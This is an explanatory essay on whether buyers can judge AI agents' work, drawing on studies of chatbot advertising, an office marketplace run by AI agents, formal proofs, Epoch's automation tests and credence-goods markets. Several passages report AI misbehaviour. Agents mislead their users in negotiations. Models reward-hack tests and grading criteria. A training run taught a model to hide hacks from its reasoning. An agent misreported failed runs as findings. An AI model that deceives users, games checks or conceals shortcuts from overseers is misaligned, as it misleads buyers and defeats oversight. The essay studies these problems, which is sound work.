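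How well an AI assistant sells may depend more on its instructions and training than on its general ability. The neutral assistant, which was not told to persuade, described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that tracks how AI assistants mention brands, found no phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo" in the first replies to 56 explicit buying requests. He cites a company-affiliated field study in which an agent trained for sales turned more website visitors into customers than one built on a frontier model. The source has a commercial interest in that result, but if it holds up, buyers should worry more about what a seller trained its assistant to do than about how capable the model is.

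### The rating of the assistant itself

How people rated the assistant is more relevant to the dispute about buyers' judgments of AI than how often they chose sponsored books. Choosing a sponsored book isn't a judgment of the assistant that recommended it, and a shop's assistant might sell many sponsored books and still lose its users' trust.

Readers gave the neutral and persuasive assistants the same average rating for overall experience, 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the search page. The labelled assistant got 4.03 and the concealing one 4.08, neither significantly different from the other chatbots. Average satisfaction, measured separately, was 4.19 for the neutral assistant and 4.16 for the persuasive one. The ratings therefore gave almost no indication of whether an assistant was serving the reader or a sponsor. If the books were equally good, readers may have had no reason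 to complain. But an assistant that steered them towards worse books might have received the same rating if they didn't find out.

A company may even get better ratings by making its advertising harder to see. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no ads, one with labelled ads or one with unlabelled ads. The participants didn't know that the experiment was about advertising, as AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) explains. They struggled to detect the ads, and rated the responses with unlabelled ads more highly. In the comparisons by Ai and colleagues, positions that made an ad more visible also tended to be less popular. A developer that trained on such preferences could end up with less noticeable advertising without deciding to hide it.

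Once Tang and colleagues disclosed the ads, people found them manipulative and intrusive. Such resentment can restrain a seller, but only if someone tells customers about the ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that software can already identify ads inserted into a chatbot's answers with high accuracy, though the evidence doesn't cover subtler forms of steering.

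An auditor who knew which books were sponsored would find the promotion easier to spot than a shopper would. Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to analyse about 1,200 conversations and found clear differences between the descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. A shopper sees only one conversation and doesn't know who paid, so those differences are much harder to notice. The experiment does not show whether buyers notice when an assistant tries to serve them but does it badly. Anthropic's office marketplace addressed that question with stronger and weaker agents.

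## Anthropic's office marketplace with stronger and weaker agents

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each had an agent, an AI model that acts on someone's behalf. In some versions of the market, participants were secretly assigned a stronger or weaker model at random. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the stronger agents got better deals, but that participants rated both kinds about the same. This comes closer than the earlier cases to the test proposed at the start, in which only the AI's capability varies while the buyers and the task stay the same.

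### Four markets with the same goods

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. At one employee's request, an agent played an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Each volunteer had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without going back to the volunteers for approval.

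Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods based on the deals from only one market, an all-Opus one with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They didn't learn which market was real until they completed a survey about the results of all four, so they had a reason to take each set of results seriously.

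### What the stronger agent was worth

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of an effect estimate at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
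| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare the same item across markets, so they don't depend on one group having better things to sell. The median item cost $12, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. In the most striking example, an employee's broken folding bicycle went to the same colleague for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, a difference about ten times the average effect for sellers.

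The estimate of $2.45 is a better guide than the larger difference highlighted by the blogger dgallitelli, who analysed the study's technical appendix. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of 30%, but these averages cover different items. Haiku sellers got an average of $18.84 from Opus buyers, slightly more than Opus sellers did, which would be odd if the averages measured only bargaining skill.

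In the appendix figures, Haiku agents made 156 sales and 145 purchases across the two mixed markets, or about two of each per person per market. At the estimated price differences, having a weaker agent cost each person roughly $11, plus whatever the two missing deals would have been worth.

Those missing deals may not have been worth much, because an agent that buys more doesn't necessarily serve its owner better. In the real market, for example, an Opus agent bought someone a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

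People couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. About 41% asked their agents to negotiate aggressively, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold, what they received or what they paid. Anthropic notes some tension with *Agentic Interactions*, a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people differ considerably in how well they instruct agents and that this affects the results.

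### What people noticed

The employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. These similar averages are weaker evidence than they look, because if one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, the ratings of underpaid Haiku sellers and overcharged Haiku buyers would cancel out. People may also think $38 is a fair price for a broken bicycle if they don't know that someone else would have got $65.

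Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the estimate is imprecise. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a larger study, found that 151 people whose negotiations involved an AI fiduciary (one with a duty to act in someone else's interest) were 0.74 points more satisfied with their agreements than 168 people in a control group. So satisfaction scores can change with what AI contributes to a negotiation, although that study didn't compare a stronger model with a weaker one.

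The most direct evidence comes from 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked their results from the Opus market higher, and 11 ranked their results from the Haiku market higher. If everyone had guessed, a split at least this uneven would occur 34.5% of the time, so the result is compatible with guessing.

The result is just as compatible with a modest ability to tell the difference. The 95% interval for the share of such people who would prefer their Opus results runs from about 41% to 78%. By the usual standard, 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus to rule out guessing. Even if the true share were 70%, fewer than 20 in a group of 28 would prefer Opus almost half the time. If the true share were 61%, as Anthropic observed, a study would need around 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

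Even perfect judges wouldn't all have preferred Opus. Luck affected what was for sale and who wanted it, so some people must have done better in the market where they had Haiku. If Opus produced the better result for only 65% of the 28 people, about 18 of them would have preferred it if they had judged perfectly, close to the 17 who did. Anthropic could check this by valuing each person's deals at the prices they gave in the interview and counting how often people ranked the more valuable set higher.

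Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents "didn't seem to notice" is reasonable only if it means that the gap didn't show up in the ratings. The study can't show that people were unable to perceive it. But participants saw all four sets of results, an advantage ordinary customers lack. A customer with one agent would learn that the bicycle sold for $38, but not that it sold for $65 in another set.

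### Missing a difference without being misled

The agents had no opportunity to persuade the people they represented, because they bargained with one another and Anthropic collected the ratings through a survey. Nothing in their instructions or the set-up resembled the shopping assistant that steered readers towards sponsored books. If people missed the gap in quality, it was because the results alone didn't make it obvious.

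Failing to see a difference in quality is a different problem from being persuaded. Suppose two agents do work worth 0.8 and 0.6 on the scale used earlier. A buyer who can't see the difference might rate both at 0.7. A buyer who has read the weaker agent's glowing account of its own work might rate that work at 0.9. Removing the account would correct the second buyer's mistake but wouldn't help the first, who needs more information.

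Pessimists predict that ratings will overstate quality more as capability rises. In Anthropic's marketplace, quality rose with the stronger agent but ratings barely changed, so if anything people overrated the weaker agent relative to the stronger one. This is the opposite of what pessimists predict, but it gives optimists little support, because the agents never spoke to their owners and so couldn't sway their ratings.

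People can also have harmless reasons for preferring help that performs worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games with three kinds of AI help. Of these, 44% preferred an adviser that suggested moves, while 19% preferred a delegate that acted for them. Yet only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The same model powered all three, and people using the adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions. They may have liked being in control, a benefit the game's scoring doesn't count.

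### Why an unseen gap matters to the seller

A provider has little reason to pay for quality that its customers can't see. Suppose the stronger agent costs $5 more per customer to run and earns each customer an extra $11, roughly the price difference estimated above. If customers could see this, the provider could charge $8 more and both sides would gain. But customers who can't see it will refuse to pay the extra $8, so the provider loses $5 on each of them by offering the better agent. The same problem arises in any market where sellers know more than buyers.

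The provider could also spend the $5 on a more impressive monthly summary. In the earlier formula, persuasion and uncheckable quality had equal weight, but if buyers can't perceive the quality at all, only persuasion raises their verdict. So although *Project Deal* contains no persuasion, it shows conditions in which a provider would profit from persuasion. At the end, 46% of participants, who did not know which model had represented them in which market, said they would pay for a service like this one.

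Real customers usually know which model they are buying, and a name or a higher price can signal quality. The experiment deliberately removed those signals. The participants were also Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade cheap items with colleagues, and people might examine the sale of a house more carefully. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, points out that most online purchases have fixed prices, which leaves a skilled bargainer little to negotiate. Dgallitelli adds that Anthropic analysed its own experiment, didn't register the analysis in advance and hasn't released the data.

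### Agents that report back

Most commercial agents will talk to the people they represent. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this in 11,200 simulated negotiations using eight models. A language model played the user, and the agent could consult this user and needed the user's consent to close a deal. In 14.3% of negotiations with a user, the agent misled or wrongly pressured that user at least once. For example, one agent urged its user to accept an offer by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said.

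Haiku 4.5, the weaker agent in Anthropic's marketplace, did this in 50% of negotiations, compared with 16.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, a newer and stronger model. If the office agents had reported back, the people with Haiku might have received both worse deals and less accurate accounts of those deals. The two GPT models had much lower rates (3.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra), but one model from the same family judged the transcripts and another played the user, which may have favoured the GPT models.

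The Claude comparison suggests that stronger models mislead their users less. The pattern doesn't hold across companies, since the small DeepSeek V4 Flash misled users at a rate of 5.1%, well below Sonnet 5's. Misleading users didn't get the agents better deals, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure rather than a tactic. They didn't measure whether it made users more satisfied, which a test of the persuasion effect would need to do.

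Anthropic seems to be taking the question of loyalty seriously. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that the company has been consulting law firms, before launching its own negotiating agents, about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Publishing the comparison

Optimists make a good point that customers don't each need to perceive quality if somebody measures it and publishes the answer. *Project Deal* is an example. No single employee could easily have discovered that Haiku was the weaker bargainer, but Anthropic did by comparing hundreds of deals, and anyone can now read the result.

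Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, describes Visa's public comparison of 22 shopping agents. Each agent had to find products for simulated shoppers who revealed only some of their requirements. The overall success rate was about 57%, and the best two agents succeeded 82% of the time. The five most expensive agents averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%, so price was a rough guide to quality. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, ranked 13 models on negotiation exercises from business school courses. They found that adding software for planning and tracking the negotiation helped weaker models most, which suggests that providers could narrow the gap without a stronger model.

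The comparison has to measure negotiating skill, however, rather than general ability. In simulations by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, larger models in the same family got better prices, and weak sellers earned up to 14% less against a strong buyer. But Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that this ordering did not hold across companies. They ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Replacing a GPT buyer with a weaker GPT model cut the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. Yet Alibaba's highly capable flagship was the worst seller against other companies' flagships, keeping only 27% of the gains.

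*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two other remedies: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would also help with the problem of perception if customers could read them.

Some failures can be detected without comparing agents. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagship models never did. A firm could prevent this with a short program that compares the payment with the cost. The same program would have approved the sale of the bicycle for $38, because it checks only whether the seller made a loss, not whether a better agent would have got $65.

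## Machine-checked mathematics and work without an answer key

A program that compares a payment with a cost takes minutes to write, and a glowing report does not change its answer. Optimists argue that AI is improving mostly on work with checks like this, and that buyers can therefore judge much of what they pay for without relying on the seller's account.

### How a test trains a model

Training on checkable rewards starts with a large set of tasks that have an automatic test. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each task, say sixteen, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. An attempt scores 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails. The training software then compares each attempt with the others:

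advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts at that task

If four of the sixteen pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. Over many rounds, behaviors that lead to passes, such as checking a calculation twice, become more common. If all sixteen attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need tasks that the model solves some of the time.

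With this method, ten thousand tasks with sixteen attempts each require 160,000 verdicts. At one second per test, a thousand computers would finish in under three minutes. If people spent ten minutes on each attempt, the time limit for the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues, the work would take nearly 27,000 hours, or about thirteen years for one person working full-time.

The AI researcher Jason Wei drew a general rule from this in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025). His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in but very little time to check. A Chinese commentary on the essay, NOTA6's *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (2026) ("Whatever is easy to verify, AI will do"), lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: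 the task has an objectively right answer, a check takes seconds, a developer can check many answers at once, the result of the check closely tracks the answer's real quality, and the score can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

A letter to an unhappy customer meets almost none of these conditions. But people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or tests for a program, and good tests increase the share of work that can be checked.

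### Thirteen million lines that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the optimists' best example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

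Human checking is slow and fallible by comparison. Wiles first presented a proof in June 1993, and experts worked on it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it. Lean accepts or rejects each step regardless of how well the author explains it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but a sceptic can download the proof and run the checker.

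The sceptic would still have to check for a few tricks. Lean lets an author mark a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry". It also lets an author add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean can list a proof's axioms and placeholders automatically. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports no placeholders and only the three standard axioms.

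Lean can't determine whether the formal statement means what people intended. If the statement had covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case Fermat himself could prove in the seventeenth century, Lean would still have accepted a valid proof of it. A formula may also not mean what it appears to mean, because of how Lean defines its terms. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0. For Fermat's theorem, a separate program confirmed that Claude's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. A new theorem may have no such reference version, in which case somebody who understands the subject must read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is far less work than reading 13 million lines, but buyers without that expertise have to trust someone else to do it.

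The checker also covers only part of what a mathematician may want. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, praised the achievement but said it reveals nothing about mathematics, only what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation that people can follow. Lean doesn't check the explanation, so a model could produce a correct proof and a misleading account of why it works.

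Even so, AI is making this kind of check much less laborious. Buzzard expects the same techniques to let people rigorously check mathematics written by AI, which now usually takes a lot of human work. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a well-known result in number theory, in three days. Here more capable AI has increased the share of work that buyers can check, as the optimists expect.

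### Answer keys that buyers don't have

Progress has also been very fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, the research group Epoch AI's test of research-level problems with definite answers. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, as the AI newsletter Latent Space reported when the model launched.

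Epoch could mark those answers because it already had the right ones. A customer who needs a number that nobody has calculated before has no answer key. She can ask for a formal proof as well, or trust the model because of its score. The score is a good reason for trust, but it shows how the model did on other people's problems.

Developers and buyers therefore need checks at different times. A developer with an answer key can train a model to be right, which benefits customers even if they can't verify any of its answers. The c in the earlier formula is only the share of work that the buyer can easily check, so it can stay low even if Wei's law holds perfectly.

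### Models doing Epoch's own work

Much paid work has no answer key. To see how models handle such work, Epoch gave six of them 11 tasks based on what its employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

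In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information. In November the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch's general index of capability, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the employee standard.

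Eleven tasks at one research group are too few to estimate how much of the economy's work is checkable. They do show how a single job can mix checkable and uncheckable work. For example, another analyst can rerun the calculations in a research report, but has to use judgment to decide whether the report answers an interesting question.

Epoch was also an unusually good judge because its staff could do all of this work better than the models, whereas most buyers who hire help with design or research couldn't. A firm that hands a task to AI for several years may end up with no employees who remember how to do it well. Epoch has already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work.

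In an earlier trial, Epoch AI had a model build an interactive website for its simulation of AI's effect on the economy. The site looked good and worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the official simulation. Wei used Instagram as an example of a product that takes a team years to build but that anyone can test by tapping around for a minute. That is a reasonable test of a photo-sharing app, but Epoch's site would have passed it despite its wrong predictions. Epoch found the errors only because it had the correct simulation to compare with.

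The Remote Labor Index gives a broader sample, with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article cites a best result of 2.5% automation, from when GPT-5 was among the models tested. That figure is out of date. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) pointed to an update from the Center for AI Safety titled "A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation".

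According to the same comment, 35.7% of the failures were incomplete or malformed deliverables, and 45.6% were work below professional standard. Any client notices a missing file, but it may take a professional to notice substandard work. If better models first stop making the mistakes that anyone can see, the remaining mistakes will be harder for clients to detect, even if there are fewer.

### Whether progress is slower without a test

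The optimists' reply also requires that AI improve faster on checkable work than elsewhere, and the evidence mostly supports this. AI went from solving almost none of FrontierMath to solving almost all of it in 14 months. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire, where the software records every win, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in early 2026, AI failed every task he set. By October the best models were meeting 65% of Epoch's criteria but still weren't producing acceptable work.

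These measures aren't comparable, however. A model that goes from meeting 30% of the criteria to meeting 90% still fails by Epoch's standard, so a pass mark can hide a great deal of progress. Progress may also look slow partly because it is hard to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, concludes that abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A fair comparison would have people grade several generations of models on both kinds of work, using the same scale.

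A clear score isn't always enough for rapid progress either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The improvement was measurable, but after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best agents achieved 15% of the gain from the human technique. Each idea needed an expensive experiment, so the task didn't meet Wei's condition that a check should take seconds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that AI is automating some components of AI research without significantly accelerating the whole process.

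Developers can try to extend the method to work that is harder to check by writing grading criteria. For the complaints assistant, the criteria might require a letter to answer the customer's question, give the correct refund and explain what happens next. A second model marks each letter against these criteria, and its marks serve as the reward. This leaves less room for persuasion than judging by general impression, because a warm tone doesn't make a wrong refund correct. But the second model is still a judge, and the judge in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment kept giving higher marks as the answers got worse.

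A model may also raise its score by meeting the easy criteria. Hong and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the 65%. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. If the list of criteria gives both equal weight, training may improve the suggestions but barely change the experiments.

If AI keeps improving faster where results are checkable, buyers may overrate its other work without any persuasion. Suppose a manager's tests put an assistant's code at 0.95 on the earlier scale, and she assumes its business advice is just as good. If the advice is really worth 0.60, she overrates it by 0.35. If the next model's code is worth 0.99 and its advice hasn't changed, her error grows to 0.39. The error distorts her verdict as persuasion would and grows with capability, though it isn't strictly a persuasion effect because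 the assistant never said anything about its advice. Epoch avoided this mistake by grading each kind of work separately.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Tests cover only some of the inputs a program could receive. A program that fails on 2% of inputs will pass fifty randomly chosen tests about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The buyer is even less likely to catch the fault when the model that wrote the program has learned what tests usually contain. In an extreme case, a program that should sort any list could recognise the lists in the test and return stored answers. This is reward hacking, and training on checkable rewards strengthens it whenever it passes the tests. A proof in Lean is much harder to fake because it has to cover every case.

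People can look for shortcuts in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In October 2026 Google described how training can spoil this method. In the case it analysed, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The figures come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

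Over the course of that run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less. The reasoning omitted 11.2% of the hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126, and the number omitted had risen from about 11 to about 46.

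In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably suppressed them in the other run. This resembles Cotra's worry that a model penalised for getting caught may learn to hide its misbehaviour. Developers can avoid the problem by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode as an example of why Google follows this practice. They also report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

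The episode is evidence about a training method, and a more capable model trained differently might be more open about its shortcuts. The ability to control what appears in the reasoning also doesn't rise steadily with capability. On a benchmark that Cheng cites, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, had more of this control than any model current in October.

### Agents' reports on their own work

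Most buyers read only what the agent tells them, as the manager reads the monthly summaries, and don't read its reasoning or write tests. Owen and Bye answer the question of whether AI can automate AI research with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced a faulty report without any apparent attempt to deceive. It had to run a small experiment on other models, but it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A specialist can see that the experiment was badly set up, but a client without that expertise might take the failures for the most interesting result in the report.

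An agent's messages to its user may also contain little information about how capable it is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of correctly solved tasks could still distinguish between models once their scores no longer did. AI judges compared transcripts in pairs, and their comparisons predicted performance on harder tasks with about a fifth of the error of predictions based on scores alone. Removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science, while removing their messages didn't change it significantly in any field.

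Buyers typically see the messages and the finished work, but providers of commercial models often withhold the full reasoning. Human buyers might notice things in the messages that the AI judges missed. The judges also had weaknesses. For example, those from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models when they appeared. But if the result carries over, buyers are forming impressions from the least informative part of the record.

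Buyers may not be able to tell whether a more capable model is also more honest. In June 2026, AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* tentatively called Anthropic's new model more reliable and honest than its predecessor, but added that "maybe it's just that it's smart enough to make me think that". In simulated negotiations run by Pan and colleagues, the newer and stronger Claude model misled its users less often than the weaker one, which is modest evidence that the greater honesty is real.

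According to Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, testers found that it communicates more clearly than earlier versions. This doesn't settle whether buyers become easier to sway, because clear writing makes errors easier to find when a report describes the work accurately, but makes an inaccurate report more convincing.

Developers could make some of these reports checkable too. If an agent says that its program works and hidden tests show that it doesn't, the developer can penalise the false report. The agent would then do best by admitting to a shortcut, whereas Google's training run penalised that admission. This works directly only where the developer has a test. Cotra's question about generalisation is still open, so it is not known whether an agent trained this way would also give an honest account of a marketing plan.

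### Gaming and persuasion in the same formula

In the earlier formula, persuasion raises the buyer's verdict by (1 − c) × m, where m is the persuasion effect, so a larger checkable share leaves less room for persuasion as long as the checks are sound. To allow for gaming, let h be the amount by which passing the checks overstates the quality of the checkable work. Then

overstatement = c × h + (1 − c) × m

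With h at 0.1 and m at 0.3, raising c from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the overstatement from 0.16 to 0.12. More checking helps as long as gaming inflates the checkable part by less than persuasion inflates the rest (h < m). But if there was no gaming when c was 0.7, and training on tests raised h to 0.1 by the time c reached 0.9, the overstatement rises from 0.09 to 0.12, and buyers judge worse than before even though they can check more.

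Checks also stop helping buyers choose once every product passes them. Suppose c is 0.9 and two products both score 1 on the checkable part. The first has an uncheckable quality of 0.5 and a persuasion effect, m, of 0.3. The second has an uncheckable quality of 0.7 and no persuasion effect. The buyer values the first at 0.98, though it is worth 0.95, and the second at its true worth of 0.97, and so picks the first. The buyer loses only 0.02, but the uncheckable tenth of the work now decides every sale, and sellers can compete on it with quality or with persuasion. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, so this may already be happening on tasks similar to those benchmarks.

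Buyers may also lower c themselves by giving better models larger jobs. Mowshowitz finds that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Such tasks often take longer to check. A buyer could find each familiar task easier to verify than it was a year ago and still verify a smaller share of the work she delegates.

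Random checks are a defence that takes little effort, even for work that has no automatic test. If the complaints assistant handled a tenth of its letters badly, a random sample of fifty would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one bad letter. The assistant can't prepare for this check as a model can prepare for familiar tests, because nobody knows in advance which letters the manager will pull. But she has to recognise a bad letter, which is easy if the customer got the wrong refund and much harder if the letter gave plausible but poor advice about the customer's legal rights.

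## Reputation where buyers cannot judge the service

A manager who can't recognise bad legal advice can still find out what other customers think of the vendor. Optimists argue that if enough customers share their experiences, a seller who does poor work should lose business even though no single buyer can judge the work. Mechanics, doctors and financial advisers have always known more about their services than their customers do, so economists have been able to test this idea in markets much older than AI.

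### Three ways to cheat a customer

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. They distinguish three kinds of fraud. If a car's cooler leaks, for example, a garage undertreats the customer by replacing only a gasket when the whole cooler is broken. It overtreats him by replacing the cooler when a gasket would have been enough, and overcharges him by replacing the gasket but billing for a cooler. The customer will notice if the car still leaks, but if it doesn't, he can't tell whether he needed the new cooler.

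Suppose an AI vendor runs the complaints assistant on a cheap model and an expensive one, and charges more for letters written by the expensive one. The vendor undertreats if it gives a difficult letter to the cheap model, overtreats if it gives an easy letter to the expensive model, and overcharges if it bills for the expensive model when the cheap one wrote the letter.

The way a seller charges affects whether it is tempted to provide too much service or too little. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews laboratory experiments in which people in the role of doctors provided too much treatment when they earned a fee for each service and too little when they earned a fixed amount per patient. An AI product that charges by use resembles the fee for each service, and a flat monthly subscription resembles the fixed amount per patient.

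### Why competition can settle on poor service

In the model behind the experiment, half the buyers have a small problem and half have a big one, but no buyer knows which kind they have. Having the problem solved is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

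With no rules, a self-interested seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two posted prices. If that price is p, then

buyer's expected gain = 0.5 × (10 − p) − 0.5 × p = 5 − p

Buyers therefore refuse any price above 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, and a price of 2 would leave the seller no profit, so competition drives the price to 3. Buyers expect 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the seller earns 1 per customer. (This assumes that a seller without customers earns nothing. In the original experiment such sellers also got 1.6, and theory predicts a price of 3 most of the time.)

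Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem. That costs 4 on average, so competition drives the price to 5. The seller still earns 1, but the buyer now gets 10 − 5 = 5. The total gain from each sale rises from 3 to 6.

An honest seller can't fix the market without rules. Her average cost is also 4, so she would lose money at a price of 3. At a price of 5 her customers would do very well, but buyers who expect the cheap treatment stay away because they think they would gain nothing.

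Buyers in this model know that sellers cheat and allow for it exactly. Optimists can reasonably say that buyers who expect flattering reports will discount them. Discounting protects buyers from overpaying, but it doesn't reward good work, because buyers discount the honest seller's reports as heavily as everyone else's.

### What the students did

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model with 936 students, who earned an average of 14 euros depending on their choices. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. The researchers varied four features of the market, which gave 16 conditions:

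- Liability forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem.
- Verifiability forced them to bill for the treatment they had actually given.
- Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition let buyers choose among four sellers instead of facing only one.

In the table, undertreatment is the share of buyers with a big problem who got the cheap treatment. The last column shows how much of the possible gain from trade the market achieved.

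| Market | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Average price paid | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 45% | 53% | 7.08 | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 7.14 | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 5.80 | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 6.44 | 16% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 5.58 | 46% |
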